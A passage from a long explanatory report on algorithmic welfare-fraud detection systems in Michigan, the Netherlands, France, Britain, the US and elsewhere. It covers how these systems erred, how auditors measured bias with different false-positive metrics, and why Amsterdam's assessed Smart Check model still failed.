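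Three years before Robodebt, MiDAS made a very similar error. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which they correctly claimed benefits. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state also ran the software on claims from as early as 2007 in a six-year "look back", so people could face questions about jobs they had left long before.

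Claimants and their lawyers objected, and in 2015 they sued. One group filed in federal court in April with the support of the United Auto Workers union. Three accused men sued the state separately, in what Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022) describes as a seven-year legal battle. In August 2015, after 22 months, the agency stopped letting the software decide alone.

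Later reviews found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong in the first batch of cases that no human had reviewed. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of the rest. That review ended in August 2017 and reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70 percent. The agency said it would refund $20.8 million (WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017)).

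Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 85 percent for the same review. The two rates differ because the 85 percent covers only the roughly 40,200 cases that the software decided alone. Staff took some part in the other 22,600 or so, and about 44 percent of those findings were also wrong.

Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the agency was still wrong in more than four out of ten accusations that staff were involved in. This is a problem for officials who defend decision systems by saying that a person makes the final decision. Staff who start with a computer's accusation and an unanswered questionnaire have little evidence to check the accusation against.

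The litigation compensated far fewer people than the review had cleared. The state argued for years that the claimants had sued too late and could not claim damages, but Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. The two sides then settled for $20 million. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the settlement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began. The agency had first estimated that the automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people, but about 3,000 shared in the settlement, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering all their clients' losses, within the Supreme Court's limits on who could claim.

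The agency could have prevented this at little cost by running MiDAS on old files before launch and asking an experienced investigator to check 20 of its fraud findings. At the error rates found later, 17 or 18 of them would have been wrong. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* puts the cost of the system at $52 million, and a few days of an investigator's time would have added little to that. The state has acknowledged that nobody double-checked the computer's conclusions.

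### Harms nobody looked for, and harms officials knew about

The three cases went wrong in different places, and an assessment would have helped in some more than others.

| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the software | Nationality raised risk scores | None; it applied the formula that officials had chosen | It treated mismatches and silence as fraud |
| Fault in the law | Officials and judges read it as requiring full repayment | None; officials departed from it | Very high penalties, which made each error worse |
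| Earliest clear warning | Parents' complaints from 2014; an internal memo in 2017 | Legal advice in 2014, before launch | Lawsuits in 2015 |
| What would have exposed the fault | The list of variables, and one case followed to the final demand | One casual worker's year on paper | Twenty findings checked by hand |

Michigan is the clearest case of a harm that nobody looked for, at least at the start. Any method that required checking real outcomes before launch would probably have caught it. The same is true of the nationality variable in the Dutch model, although officials did not simply overlook it, since they kept the variable and then told a regulator that they did not use it. The Dutch repayment rule and the Australian formula were known problems, so the assessor's main task would have been to get the finding to someone who could not suppress it.

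Officials had a financial reason not to check whether the accusations were correct. Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax service had to recover enough from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which rewarded recovery whether or not the accusation was right. The Australian government had included the expected savings from Robodebt in its budget. In Michigan, the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS, a news service that covers the state government. In each country, a false accusation that produced a payment counted as a gain in the accounts. An assessor who treats all the money recovered as a benefit will therefore count some of the harm as benefit. To find out how much of the money people actually owed, the assessor needs to check a sample of cases independently.

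An assessor cannot rely on what an agency says about its own system. The Dutch tax service denied in a letter that it used nationality, and that denial stood for 21 months. The head of the benefits department withdrew it only in the month when inspectors came to question staff and look at the computers. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will also rest mostly on the deployer's own description, so an agency could make the same denial there.

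Lawyers in the Australian and Dutch departments reached the right answer in their 2014 advice and 2017 memo, using the same information as their colleagues. Their advice had no effect because the managers who received it could decide what to do with it. The Dutch tax service could have sent Palmen's memo to the Ombudsman, who was then investigating the same families and published a critical report five months later. Even so, the problems were less obvious at the time than they may now seem. Dutch judges upheld the repayment rule for years, and Australian officials had occasionally used averages before 2015 without a public outcry. Some of the people involved probably believed that they were protecting public money from fraud.

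## What does testing against real outcomes reveal?

Michigan's agency could have learned how often its software was wrong by checking twenty fraud findings by hand. An auditor who wants to know which groups the errors harm most needs a list of the people the system flagged, the result of each check, and each person's group. Few auditors have had all three, so published audits cover different questions depending on who did them and what data they could get.

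### Four ways to count wrong flags

Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 claimants in its southern district, and 200 of them have an error in their claim. Its model flags 100 people. Inspectors find errors in 40 of their claims and none in the other 60.

| South | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 740 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

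The 60 people are false positives. In practice the agency usually checks only the people it flags, so it would not know the numbers in the "not flagged" row. To estimate those numbers, it has to check some claimants at random.

The northern district also has 1,000 claimants, but 400 of them have an error. The model flags 100 people there too, and is again wrong about 60 of them. An auditor can compare the districts on four measures.

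| Measure | Formula | South | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | all flags ÷ everyone in the group | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ everyone without an error | 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5% | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |

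The false positive rate is the only measure that differs between the districts. A claimant who has done everything right has a 10 percent chance of being flagged in the northern district and a 7.5 percent chance in the southern one.

Better software can't remove this conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group with an error, and *w* the false positives as a share of the whole group. People without an error make up 1 − *p* of the group, so:

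false positive rate = *w* ÷ (1 − *p*)

This gives false positive rates of 0.06 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5% in the south and 0.06 ÷ 0.6 = 10% in the north. If *w* is the same in both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ unless *w* is zero, which means that the model never flags anyone wrongly.

The agency could lower the northern false positive rate to 7.5 percent by wrongly flagging only 45 of the 600 people without an error. If 60 percent of its flags are still wrong, it would correctly flag another 30 people, for a total of 75 flags in the north compared with 100 in the south. It would then find 30 of the 400 errors in the north and 40 of the 200 in the south. The north would get fewer checks despite having more errors, which southern claimants could reasonably call unfair.

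COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, became a famous example of the conflict between two measures of fairness. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova then proved that no imperfect score can have both equal error rates and equal predictive value when the groups reoffend at different rates.

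An assessor therefore has to decide which inequality matters most. The false positive rate seems the best guide to the harm done to people who followed the rules. The false discovery rate bears on suitability, since a system that is wrong about most of the people it flags is hard to justify. An auditor can calculate the share flagged without knowing who really made an error, and it is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on inspectors' judgement, which may be biased.

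### Outsiders with Rotterdam's model

The journalists who investigated Rotterdam's fraud model could measure only the share of people it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes almost two years of requests to governments across Europe for code, data and documents. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam gave them a trained model. The city refused to share its training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found real records, without names or postcodes, in the code of the file containing the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed these by accident.

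The reporters, who worked with WIRED, ran two tests on each of the 315 variables. In the simple test, they scored the people in the data and compared how many from each group landed in the top tenth, the city's threshold for an investigation. In the controlled test, they made two copies of the data that differed in only one variable, for example by making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They then scored both copies, so any difference in the results had to come from that variable.

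Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall, but in the controlled test, having one child made people only 1.09 times as likely to be flagged. Most of the parents' disadvantage therefore came from other things that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Language had a much stronger effect. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. It also more often flagged the many people whose spoken language was recorded as code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand.

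The results for women show why an auditor needs both tests. When only the sex was changed, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. In the simple test, the gap in average scores was only about half as large, because other characteristics raised men's scores or lowered women's. When the simple test was run on artificial data that the reporters built to resemble the real records, the model flagged men slightly more often. An auditor who relied on that result would have missed that the model penalised people for being women.

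The effects also add up. When the reporters turned everyone in the data into a migrant mother, the model put more than 26 percent of them above the threshold, more than five times the share when they turned everyone into a single Dutch man. Some of these invented people may be unrealistic, such as a parent of small children who is over 60, but the reporters got mostly similar results on their artificial data. Readers can try combinations on *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, an interactive website built around the model.

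Rotterdam withheld the outcome of each investigation, so the reporters could not calculate a false positive rate for any group. The city's documents do allow a rough estimate of the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who had broken no rule. In a random sample, about 21 percent of claimants had broken some rule, intentionally or not. The city found its model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If this means that flagged people had broken a rule one and a half times as often, about 68 of every 100 flags were wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little too harsh if this estimate is right, but 68 wrong flags in every 100 is a lot for a system that led to home visits and bank statement checks.

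The city's code contained a script that tested whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The city confirmed that nobody had used it, though staff could have run it each year when Rotterdam retrained the model. Later internal tests found bias, and the city changed the variables four times before it gave up on the model in 2021. It told the reporters that its own testing had led to similar conclusions.

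### The French agency's published formula

France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, produces the score that led an inspector to visit Juliette. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the campaign against the score, says that CNAF calculates more than 13 million scores a month. For years CNAF refused to release the code it was using. On 15 January 2026 it published the code of a new model that went into use that month.

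CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a model that gives each household characteristic a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into the probability of an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. Receiving the minimum income benefit raises the score, as does having a partner without work or a child who is a student. An income above one and a half times the minimum wage lowers it.

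CNAF left out sex, nationality, address, records of earlier checks and how often people contact the agency. It kept a sensitive characteristic only if the benefit rules could explain a link with errors. This selection is much stricter than Rotterdam's, but it doesn't determine which groups get high scores. A formula without a variable for single mothers can still give them high scores if their incomes, benefits and family changes resemble those of households with errors.

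CNAF's statisticians examined the scores of everyone who received benefits in 2024. La Quadrature du Net obtained their study and summarises it in a court brief, *Mémoire en observations* (2026). Under both the old model and the new one, people on the minimum income benefit, on support for single parents and on the allowance for families with a disabled child each made up a larger share of the highest-scoring 5 percent than of all recipients.

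CNAF told the court that this study, by its own staff, was not reliable or significant. The campaigners replied that the study covered everyone, so it could not have a bad sample, and that nearly everyone the agency checks because of a score is in the top 5 percent. In 2021, score-based checks affected about 1.9 percent of households. According to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1 percent. The campaigners are probably right that the imbalance continues at the very top, but the study does not measure its size there. Nor does it measure wrong flags, because the statisticians compared scores and not the results of checks.

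The agency also defended its targeting by saying that it tends by design to affect low-income households more than better-off ones. This amounts to claiming that *p* differs between groups, which is plausible because people on means-tested benefits have to report more changes. The campaigners answer that targeting poorer people by design is what makes the system discriminatory.

CNAF has better data for settling the factual part of this argument than almost any other agency. Every year it checks 6,000 recipients chosen at random, and it built the new model from 12,000 of these files, about 18 percent of which had an overpayment of the kind the model looks for. CNAF could use the random files to compare the false positive rates for single parents and couples. It would also have to decide what counts as a wrong flag. Only 7 percent of the checks that the score triggered in 2024 ended in a finding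 of fraud, but the model looks for overpayments whether or not they are fraudulent, so by CNAF's standard a flag is correct even if the overpayment came from an honest mistake.

Fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more had joined by January 2026. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court. The written stage was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the campaigners expected a hearing that spring. They want the French judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In February they were still waiting for the code of the model CNAF was using when they sued.

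### Denmark: documents without data

Amnesty International's researchers obtained no models or data in Denmark. *How We Did It*, their account for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that the welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, gave them redacted design documents and rejected their requests for a joint audit. The agency said the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models.

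The researchers then made a less intrusive request, for the demographic make-up of the people the algorithms had scored and the results of their cases. The agency said it didn't hold demographic data and that it overwrote its information on high-risk cases, so it had no history to share. If that is accurate, the agency can't test its past decisions for bias either, which is a more serious problem than its refusal to let Amnesty International do so.

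The researchers had to rely on documents and conversations. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they held 34 interviews with officials, politicians, academics, journalists and people affected by the system, and ran two discussion groups with affected people. One model, Model Abroad, scored people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The documents showed that another, Really Single, relied heavily on scores for housing and "atypical" residence. Living with grandparents is common in migrant families, so the researchers could explain how the model might single them out, but not how often it did.

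This kind of evidence can show that a design is risky. It is also strong evidence of harms that no error rate captures. People with disabilities, for example, could describe how constant checks affected their mental health. But it can't refute an agency's claim that its system treats groups equally. The Danish authorities disputed some of the findings, and without the data neither side could prove its point.

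### Britain's department tests itself

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has records of the claims it receives, which ones were flagged, and the results. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't pay their bills before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record of the system, describes a statistical model that rates these requests for fraud risk before the department pays. Wrongly flagging a request can therefore delay money for someone who has just said they need it urgently.

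The department's analysts tested the model for fairness in February 2024, according to Lim's *AI was meant to make the DWP benefits system more efficient*. The annual report mentioned the analysis but did not publish the results, an omission Public Law Project criticised in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained the 11-page document under freedom of information law. The analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department nevertheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

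Both statements can be true. A disparity is statistically significant if chance is unlikely to have produced it, and with hundreds of thousands of requests even a tiny gap will be significant. The department needed to show how large the gaps were and how they affected the people concerned. Although an official reviews a request before refusing it, the review itself delays the money.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*). DWP's next assessment, the *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), is public and covers the year to March 2025. In it the department weighs the measured disparities against the scale of fraud, the model's safeguards and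 the delay for claimants, and judges whether the model is a reasonable and proportionate control. This is close to the last step of the proportionality test, although the department is assessing its own model.

The benefits in that balance look small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Officials had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model marked as high-risk. The department paid £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25 alone, so the direct saving is roughly 0.2 percent of spending if the other years were similar. The department adds that its wider improvements to fraud controls have prevented much larger losses, but those improvements would presumably continue without the model. An assessor would also need the number of false positives, meaning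 people whom the model flagged and officials then cleared.

The dispute has continued since publication. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model profiles around a million people a year, and that internal analyses of several pilot tools also found disparities. The department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The British case still shows that an agency can test its own model regularly, though the public could read the results only after a charity's information request and pressure from a parliamentary committee.

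### Researchers and regulators with the records

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, then linked the estimates to audit records. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The range is wide because each taxpayer's race was known only as a probability.

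Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The researchers used the results of random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. If the IRS had selected the credit claimants who underreported the most tax, it would not have audited Black claimants more often. The gap grew when the simulated software tried to minimise the false discovery rate, which is the share of audits that find nothing wrong, or when it looked for wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. An agency that lowers its false discovery rate can therefore make its selection more unequal. In 2023 the head of the IRS acknowledged the disparity to the Senate and promised far fewer audits of people who claim the credit.

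The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simpler system. Students who live away from home get a larger grant, and until 2023 DUO used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile scored students on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents' home. Vocational students and those who lived near their parents got higher risk scores. In 2023 lawyers told reporters that nearly all the students they defended against fraud accusations had a migration background.

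DUO had no data on ethnicity. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, could supply figures for groups of students without identifying anyone, and auditors used these to confirm that students with a non-European migration background got high scores more often than students of Dutch origin. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used software to sort the records of more than 250,000 students into clusters and look for unusual scores, without any information on origin. The disparities they found matched the known ones. Their simulations also showed that such a tool can detect bias that is not there, so auditors should investigate a suspicious cluster before concluding that it shows bias. The minister apologised in 2024, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more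 than 10,000 students.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had refused to explain its fraud algorithm, but the state inspectorate that had criticised it in 2018 still held data on about 6,000 people investigated in 2017. The agency had chosen roughly a thousand of them at random, and its algorithm had chosen the rest. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained the data from the inspectorate in aggregate form and published their analysis in 2024. The algorithm had disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. The random sample let the reporters estimate how common errors were in each group, which the Rotterdam reporters could not do.

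Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, makes a different kind of decision, one that helps the person selected. Its staff use the search platform TalentClue to find and shortlist candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the service's records of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so a compliance check based only on these figures would have found the system fair.

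At the shortlisting stage, however, staff selected 7.43 percent of women and 9.45 percent of men for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.79, just below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. It was 0.76 for full-time jobs, while women did slightly better than men for part-time ones. The gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so audits in those two years would have reached opposite conclusions. People over 55 make up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the records. Either the service had excluded them or somebody had removed them from the data.

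Some of these results are weaker than others. Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications or experience, which employers consider, and 24 percent of records did not state a gender. The results by country of origin are the weakest. The paper reports only 242 candidates from outside the EU and gives the share forwarded to employers as 0.077 percent, which would be less than one person. The apparent equality in hiring is also uncertain, because the service does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist.

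Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the staff. TalentClue keeps its ranking method secret even from Barcelona Activa, and nobody recorded staff's search terms or the candidates the platform left out. Staff could filter by sex and age, but the platform did not record when they did. The paper recommends continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits. Galdón-Clavell works for the auditing company Eticas, which has an interest in that recommendation, but the change between 2017 and 2022 supports it.

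### Missing ethnicity, old investigations and human officials

Auditors lack data on ethnicity more often than on any other characteristic. European agencies rarely record it, partly because data protection law treats it as especially sensitive. They use substitutes instead, and each leaves out some information. Big Brother Watch says that the British department uses nationality as a substitute for ethnicity, which will miss any bias against Black or Asian claimants with British passports (Computer Weekly). Guessing race from names and neighbourhoods, as the American researchers did, works for large groups but not for individuals. The Dutch approach, in which a statistics office supplies group totals, seems the best of these, because the benefits agency never sees anyone's origin. However, it requires two public bodies to cooperate, and an agency that does not want to know whether its system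 is biased has no reason to request the totals.

A deeper problem is the labels, the records of which past claims contained errors. In most systems, they come from cases that officials or earlier models selected for investigation. Some of Rotterdam's past cases came from anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If neighbours report single mothers more readily than couples, the files will contain more single mothers with errors, and a model trained on them will rate single mothers as higher risk. An auditor who tests the model against the same files will find that it predicts well. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in the random sample, which gives an idea of how unrepresentative such files can be.

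Random checks solve much of this problem, but inspectors can still be stricter with some people than with others. The checks also intrude on people whom nobody suspects, and an agency needs thousands of them to measure errors in small groups. France already does 6,000 a year and the IRS has its own programme, so a national agency can clearly afford them. A small town might have to share the work with others. Police face recognition is easier to test in this respect, because a tester knows in advance who is in each photograph.

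Almost none of these audits compared a system with officials choosing cases without it. The main exception is Amsterdam, which compared a welfare model with its case workers in a pilot. Without that comparison, an audit can show that a system treats groups unequally but not that officials would treat them better. They might not, given that the Dutch anti-fraud team asked for parents' nationalities by hand. Rotterdam could have made the comparison from its own files, because until 2021 it selected some people with the model, some at random and others through themed campaigns.

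The comparison matters less to those who object to risk profiling itself. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling, which it considers discriminatory and liable to mislead (Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026)). The results from Rotterdam, Sweden and the United States support much of that argument. But under a ban agencies would still have to choose whom to check, and an agency that went back to tips and hunches would keep fewer records to audit. Random selection would avoid bias in choosing people but would find fewer errors. In Rotterdam, on the estimate above, it would have found about 11 fewer per 100 checks.

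## Why did Amsterdam's carefully assessed system still fail?

Before Amsterdam used Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), a statistical model for choosing which welfare applicants to investigate, the city tested it for bias and ran the same test on the caseworkers it would replace. Amsterdam also carried out a human rights assessment, took outside advice and consulted a council that included benefit recipients. When the city tried the model on real applicants in 2023, it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city abandoned it. Few public bodies have used so many methods on one system, so Smart Check is a good test of those methods.

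### What the city built

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and sends doubtful ones to the city's investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator. In 2019 the city began designing software to make the first selection instead of the caseworker. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 residents from debt collection. These figures come from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms.

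The developers used the results of 3,400 past investigations and settled on 15 variables, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses a person had on file. The city left out sex and nationality, and also left out postcodes because postcodes can be a proxy for ethnicity. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each variable and adds them up. This lets an official see which facts raised a score, which is very hard with 500 decision trees like Rotterdam's. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

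### Who approved it and who objected

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a DPIA, a FRAIA, a separate AI impact assessment and a security scan. The entry links to the DPIA but not to the FRAIA, so readers can't see there how the team answered the questions about necessity and less harmful alternatives.

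The Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare, opposed the plan. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings with the council. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that some variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory, that the city would process a great deal of personal data to find a few irregularities, and that there was too little transparency and democratic control.

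The developers removed age and several other variables and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but they continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it, because its members feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. He may be right, but the council had also made an argument about proportionality that didn't depend on emotion, pointing out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city's own numbers are roughly consistent with that, since caseworkers flagged around 7 percent of people in ordinary practice and fewer than half of the investigations found a problem.

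The city could have answered that caseworkers already read every application, so running the same data through a model added little intrusion. This reply is reasonable if the model makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. Unlike the council's case, the city's therefore depended on the test results.

Amsterdam's elected city councillors had less say than the Participation Council. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told reporters the councillors first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

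### The first model and its correction

The city first tried the model in a dry run on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The May 2022 results showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman.

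Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The city had chosen the last measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent worse. On the false positive rate, which covers only people whose applications were in order, it treated them 70 percent worse.

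The two measures conflict for the same reason as in the example of the northern and southern districts. Here 53 percent of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 percent of the others. The city's measure was defensible, but a model could satisfy it and still flag foreigners who had done everything right more often than Dutch applicants who had done the same. Problem applications are far more common in these figures than in ordinary practice, so the figures probably come from old investigation files and overstate an ordinary applicant's chance of a flag.

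When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A model trained on officials' decisions can copy their bias, and Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned of historic biases in the data. But this model was trained on the results of investigations. If caseworkers refer 100 women for investigation on weak grounds and 100 men on strong ones, investigators might find problems with 40 of the women and 60 of the men. Men would then look riskier in the data. This would explain why the model erred in the other direction, though nobody has shown that it is what happened.

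The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so it reweighted the training data. A file with a weight of 2 counts as much as two files with a weight of 1. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western files and 47 of 100 Western files contain a problem, and the team wants both groups to count as having 53. It gives each non-Western file with a problem a weight of 0.88 (53 ÷ 60) and each Western one a weight of 1.13 (53 ÷ 47). For files without a problem, it raises the weight of non-Western files and lowers the weight of Western ones. The weighted data then contain no overall link between nationality and problems, so proxies for nationality should lose much of their effect.

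The correction worked for the groups and the measure the team had designed it for. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of false positives. In an internal test, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, and so did the gap in the false positive rate between parents and other applicants. The city didn't notice the gap for parents because its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

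Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its algorithms, warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The city had an earlier warning in October 2020, when a researcher named Goedhart completed a study at the City of Amsterdam comparing methods for making algorithms fairer. According to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, Goedhart concluded that these methods don't always work as promised, and that the result depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

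### The pilot on real applicants

The sources disagree about when the pilot took place. Openresearch.amsterdam dates it from April to August 2023, the Algorithm Register from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model started with a limited set of applicants, while Lighthouse Reports says it checked all incoming applications, so the city may have started with some applicants in spring and expanded to all of them in June.

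Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, reports that the Smart Check model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26 percent. The city told people about the model on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. This is weak evidence that they consented, because people who need money to live on may worry that opting out will look suspicious.

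Staff checked each flagged application against six questions, partly to stop them from trusting the score too much. One question was whether the three data points that most influenced the model clearly indicated that the application was unlawful. Others concerned income, assets and residence status. Staff then sent the application either to an enforcement specialist or back to an ordinary income consultant, who made the final decision in both cases. Çapkurt concludes that the law on automated decisions probably did not prohibit this arrangement, because officials had real discretion, and that the profiling had a legal basis. It is less clear whether the city told applicants why the model had flagged them.

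In the pilot, the corrected model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

The city's final evaluation was more favourable. It found that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two sides may disagree partly because they counted different things. The model flagged 26 percent of applications, compared with the usual 7 percent or so, but the staff with the checklist sent some of those people back without a full investigation.

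The comparison with caseworkers also depends on whether a human reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, and the sources disagree about this. The Pulitzer Center reports that one did. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the old process, which left the city with no comparison. Çapkurt and the register describe something in between, in which some staff checked the applications that the model had flagged, and others handled the rest and could still refer them. On that description, no caseworker independently chose from the same set of applications. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, which would weaken its claim that the model did better.

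### Why did the bias reverse?

Flags rose because more than half of the training files were worth investigating, compared with roughly 7 percent of people in ordinary practice. Suppose half of the training files had a problem, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56 percent chance of one. The odds at that score are 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27. Among ordinary applications, where 7 percent have a problem, the starting odds are 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075, instead of 1. The same score then corresponds to odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, which is a chance of roughly 9 percent. To keep the threshold's original meaning, the city would have had to raise it from 0.56 to about 0.94.

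Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix. The city could also have easily foreseen it, because it had a year of ordinary applications and could have counted how many scored above 0.56 without investigating anyone.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The team may have overcorrected for nationality, especially if it judged the reweighted model on the same applications in which it had found the bias. A correction that works for one year's applicants may not work for the next year's. But overcorrection doesn't explain the result for women, since the team made no correction for sex.

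Staff judgement may have contributed to the apparent bias. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application was not worth investigating, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation. If staff in the pilot were more likely to clear women and Dutch applicants whom the model had flagged, the model would look biased against those groups.

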